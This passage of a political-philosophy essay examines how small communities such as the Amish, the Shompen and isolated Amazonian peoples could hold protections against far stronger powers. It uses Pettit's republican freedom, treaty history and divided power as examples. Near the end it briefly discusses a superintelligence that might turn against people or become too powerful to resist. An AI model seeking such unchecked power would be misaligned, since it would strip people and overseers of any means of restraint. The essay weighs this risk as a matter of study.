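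Rapid economic growth outside a community could make land the hardest of these things to keep. Suppose an Amish farm is worth $1 million, earns $100,000 a year and pays a 1% land tax, or $10,000. If the surrounding economy grew a hundredfold and land prices rose in proportion while the farm's income stayed the same, the tax would be $1 million a year, ten times that income. The family could then lose the farm even if nobody tried to take it. A guarantee of land would also have to allow for the community's own growth. The Amish population doubles about every 20 years, and at that rate it would exceed 400 million in two centuries.

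A society that refuses advanced weapons needs a protector that has them, and the protector could then dominate it. Amodei's plan would put pressure on small countries. He wants a coalition of democracies to achieve military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support its strategy. Under Pettit's definition, such an offer is not interference, since it adds an option. But a country that refused might be surrounded by much better armed neighbours, which would make staying out less safe than before.

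Some technologies affect whole regions, so people can't opt out individually. Amodei suggests that gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. This would take one or a few central actions, whereas a medical campaign would have to treat millions of people. A village that objected would lose its mosquitoes anyway. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, most of them small children in Africa, so giving every village a veto would be indefensible. Pettit requires that everyone be able to exercise basic liberties at the same time, which sets a sensible limit on the freedom to refuse. Under that limit, anyone can refuse an injection, but a village can't insist on keeping mosquitoes that infect its neighbours. The village should still have a hearing, and compensation if the project harms it.

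Refusal can affect outsiders too. In 2014 unvaccinated Amish missionaries brought measles home to Ohio from the Philippines, and 383 people caught it.

### Who speaks for the members

If a community's elders can punish anyone who disobeys, a strong actor that leaves the community alone also protects the elders' domination of its members. Members therefore need to be able to leave, which requires not only the freedom to go but also a language that outsiders understand, some useful education and a place that will take them in. The Amish join their church as young adults. Those who leave before joining can usually keep in touch with their families, but those who leave afterwards may lose contact with almost everyone they know.

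Children don't choose the community they are born into, and they can't leave it. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked what the children wanted, since a child might hope to become a pianist or an astronaut. Courts give parents less freedom when a child's life is at risk. They generally let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions but order transfusions for young children.

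That distinction will be harder to maintain if medicine improves greatly. If a treatment would save one child in 1,000, a state can let parents refuse it at little risk. But if outsiders could prevent nearly every death before old age, refusing almost anything would endanger a child's life, and the exception for children could leave the community with little right to refuse. A possible compromise is to guarantee each child basic medicine and enough education to leave, and let the community decide the rest. This would still change the community. Parents have long had to accept similar limits, though, and according to the encyclopedia, children's rights in general have reduced parents' arbitrary power without destroying the family.

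The strong actor can also choose which members it listens to. In 2022 the tribal council of Little and Great Nicobar consented to the Great Nicobar project, which covers land that the Shompen use. The council, whose leaders are Nicobarese, withdrew its consent a few months later, complaining that officials had rushed it and withheld information, but the government went ahead with the project.

### How long a promise lasts

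In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills, in what is now South Dakota, to the Sioux. The treaty allowed no sale of the land unless three quarters of the adult men signed. After prospectors found gold, Congress took the hills in 1877 with the signatures of about 10% of them. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux around $105 million, including interest. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion, because they want the land.

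Even a fairly trustworthy power becomes risky to rely on over a long enough period. If there is a 1% chance each year that it will withdraw its promise, the promise has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the promise will probably last a century but has only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

A superintelligence might be steadier than a parliament, because it need not age, lose elections or have successors with other ideas. Sparrow says this would not make people free unless the machine was unable to turn against them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He also suspects that a mind with fixed desires would not be a real agent. Luck replies that a decent person may be incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun and is still an agent. Luck seems right about that,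 but Sparrow also warns that, with a permanent limit, the machine would keep acting on any mistake its makers had made about what people want.

### Which protections the weak could hold

According to the encyclopedia, Pettit and his allies want to limit the master's power or reduce how much others depend on him, rather than make him a better person. Laws can limit his power, but only if the strong obey the courts. In 2002 India's Supreme Court ordered the authorities to close the road through the Jarawa reserve, but vehicles were still using it two decades later.

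Democracy is the usual answer to a government that ignores the law. Simpson (2017) objects in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit (2019) reject this argument in *Preserving Republican Freedom*. Whoever is right about individuals in general, a very small minority like the Shompen has reason to worry, because its 300 people would have 300 votes in a country of 1.4 billion.

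Weapons sometimes protect a much weaker party. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. But they protect a government that dominates its own people. A tiny community could not build such weapons, and if it could, stronger powers would have a reason to contain it.

Divided power requires the least of the weak, because others restrain the strong. It works better when the strong have to act together. Suppose five bodies, such as a parliament, a court and three provinces, each have an independent 10% chance of wanting to seize a community's land. If any one of them could do it alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one would. If all five had to agree, the chance would be one in 100,000. Real institutions are never this independent, since the same panic or gold rush can influence all of them, but requiring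 several to agree still helps a great deal.

Ecuador is a partial example. The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in isolation in and around Yasuní National Park. In August 2023, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop oil production in part of the park. In a judgment published in 2025, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that Ecuador had failed to protect the two peoples and told it to respect the vote. The isolated peoples had no votes or lawyers of their own, but voters and judges could act for them. Still, the government had closed only a handful of more than 200 wells by the original deadline.

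If a single superintelligence became too powerful for anyone to resist, none of these protections would work unless it chose to respect them. Humans would have to secure them earlier, by making sure that several parties remain able to stop any system or owner from becoming that powerful. Sparrow goes further, arguing that concern for freedom is a good reason to halt all research that might lead to superintelligence. A halt would protect people's freedom only if everyone capable of building a superintelligence stopped, and it would prevent or at least delay the medicine that Amodei hopes for.
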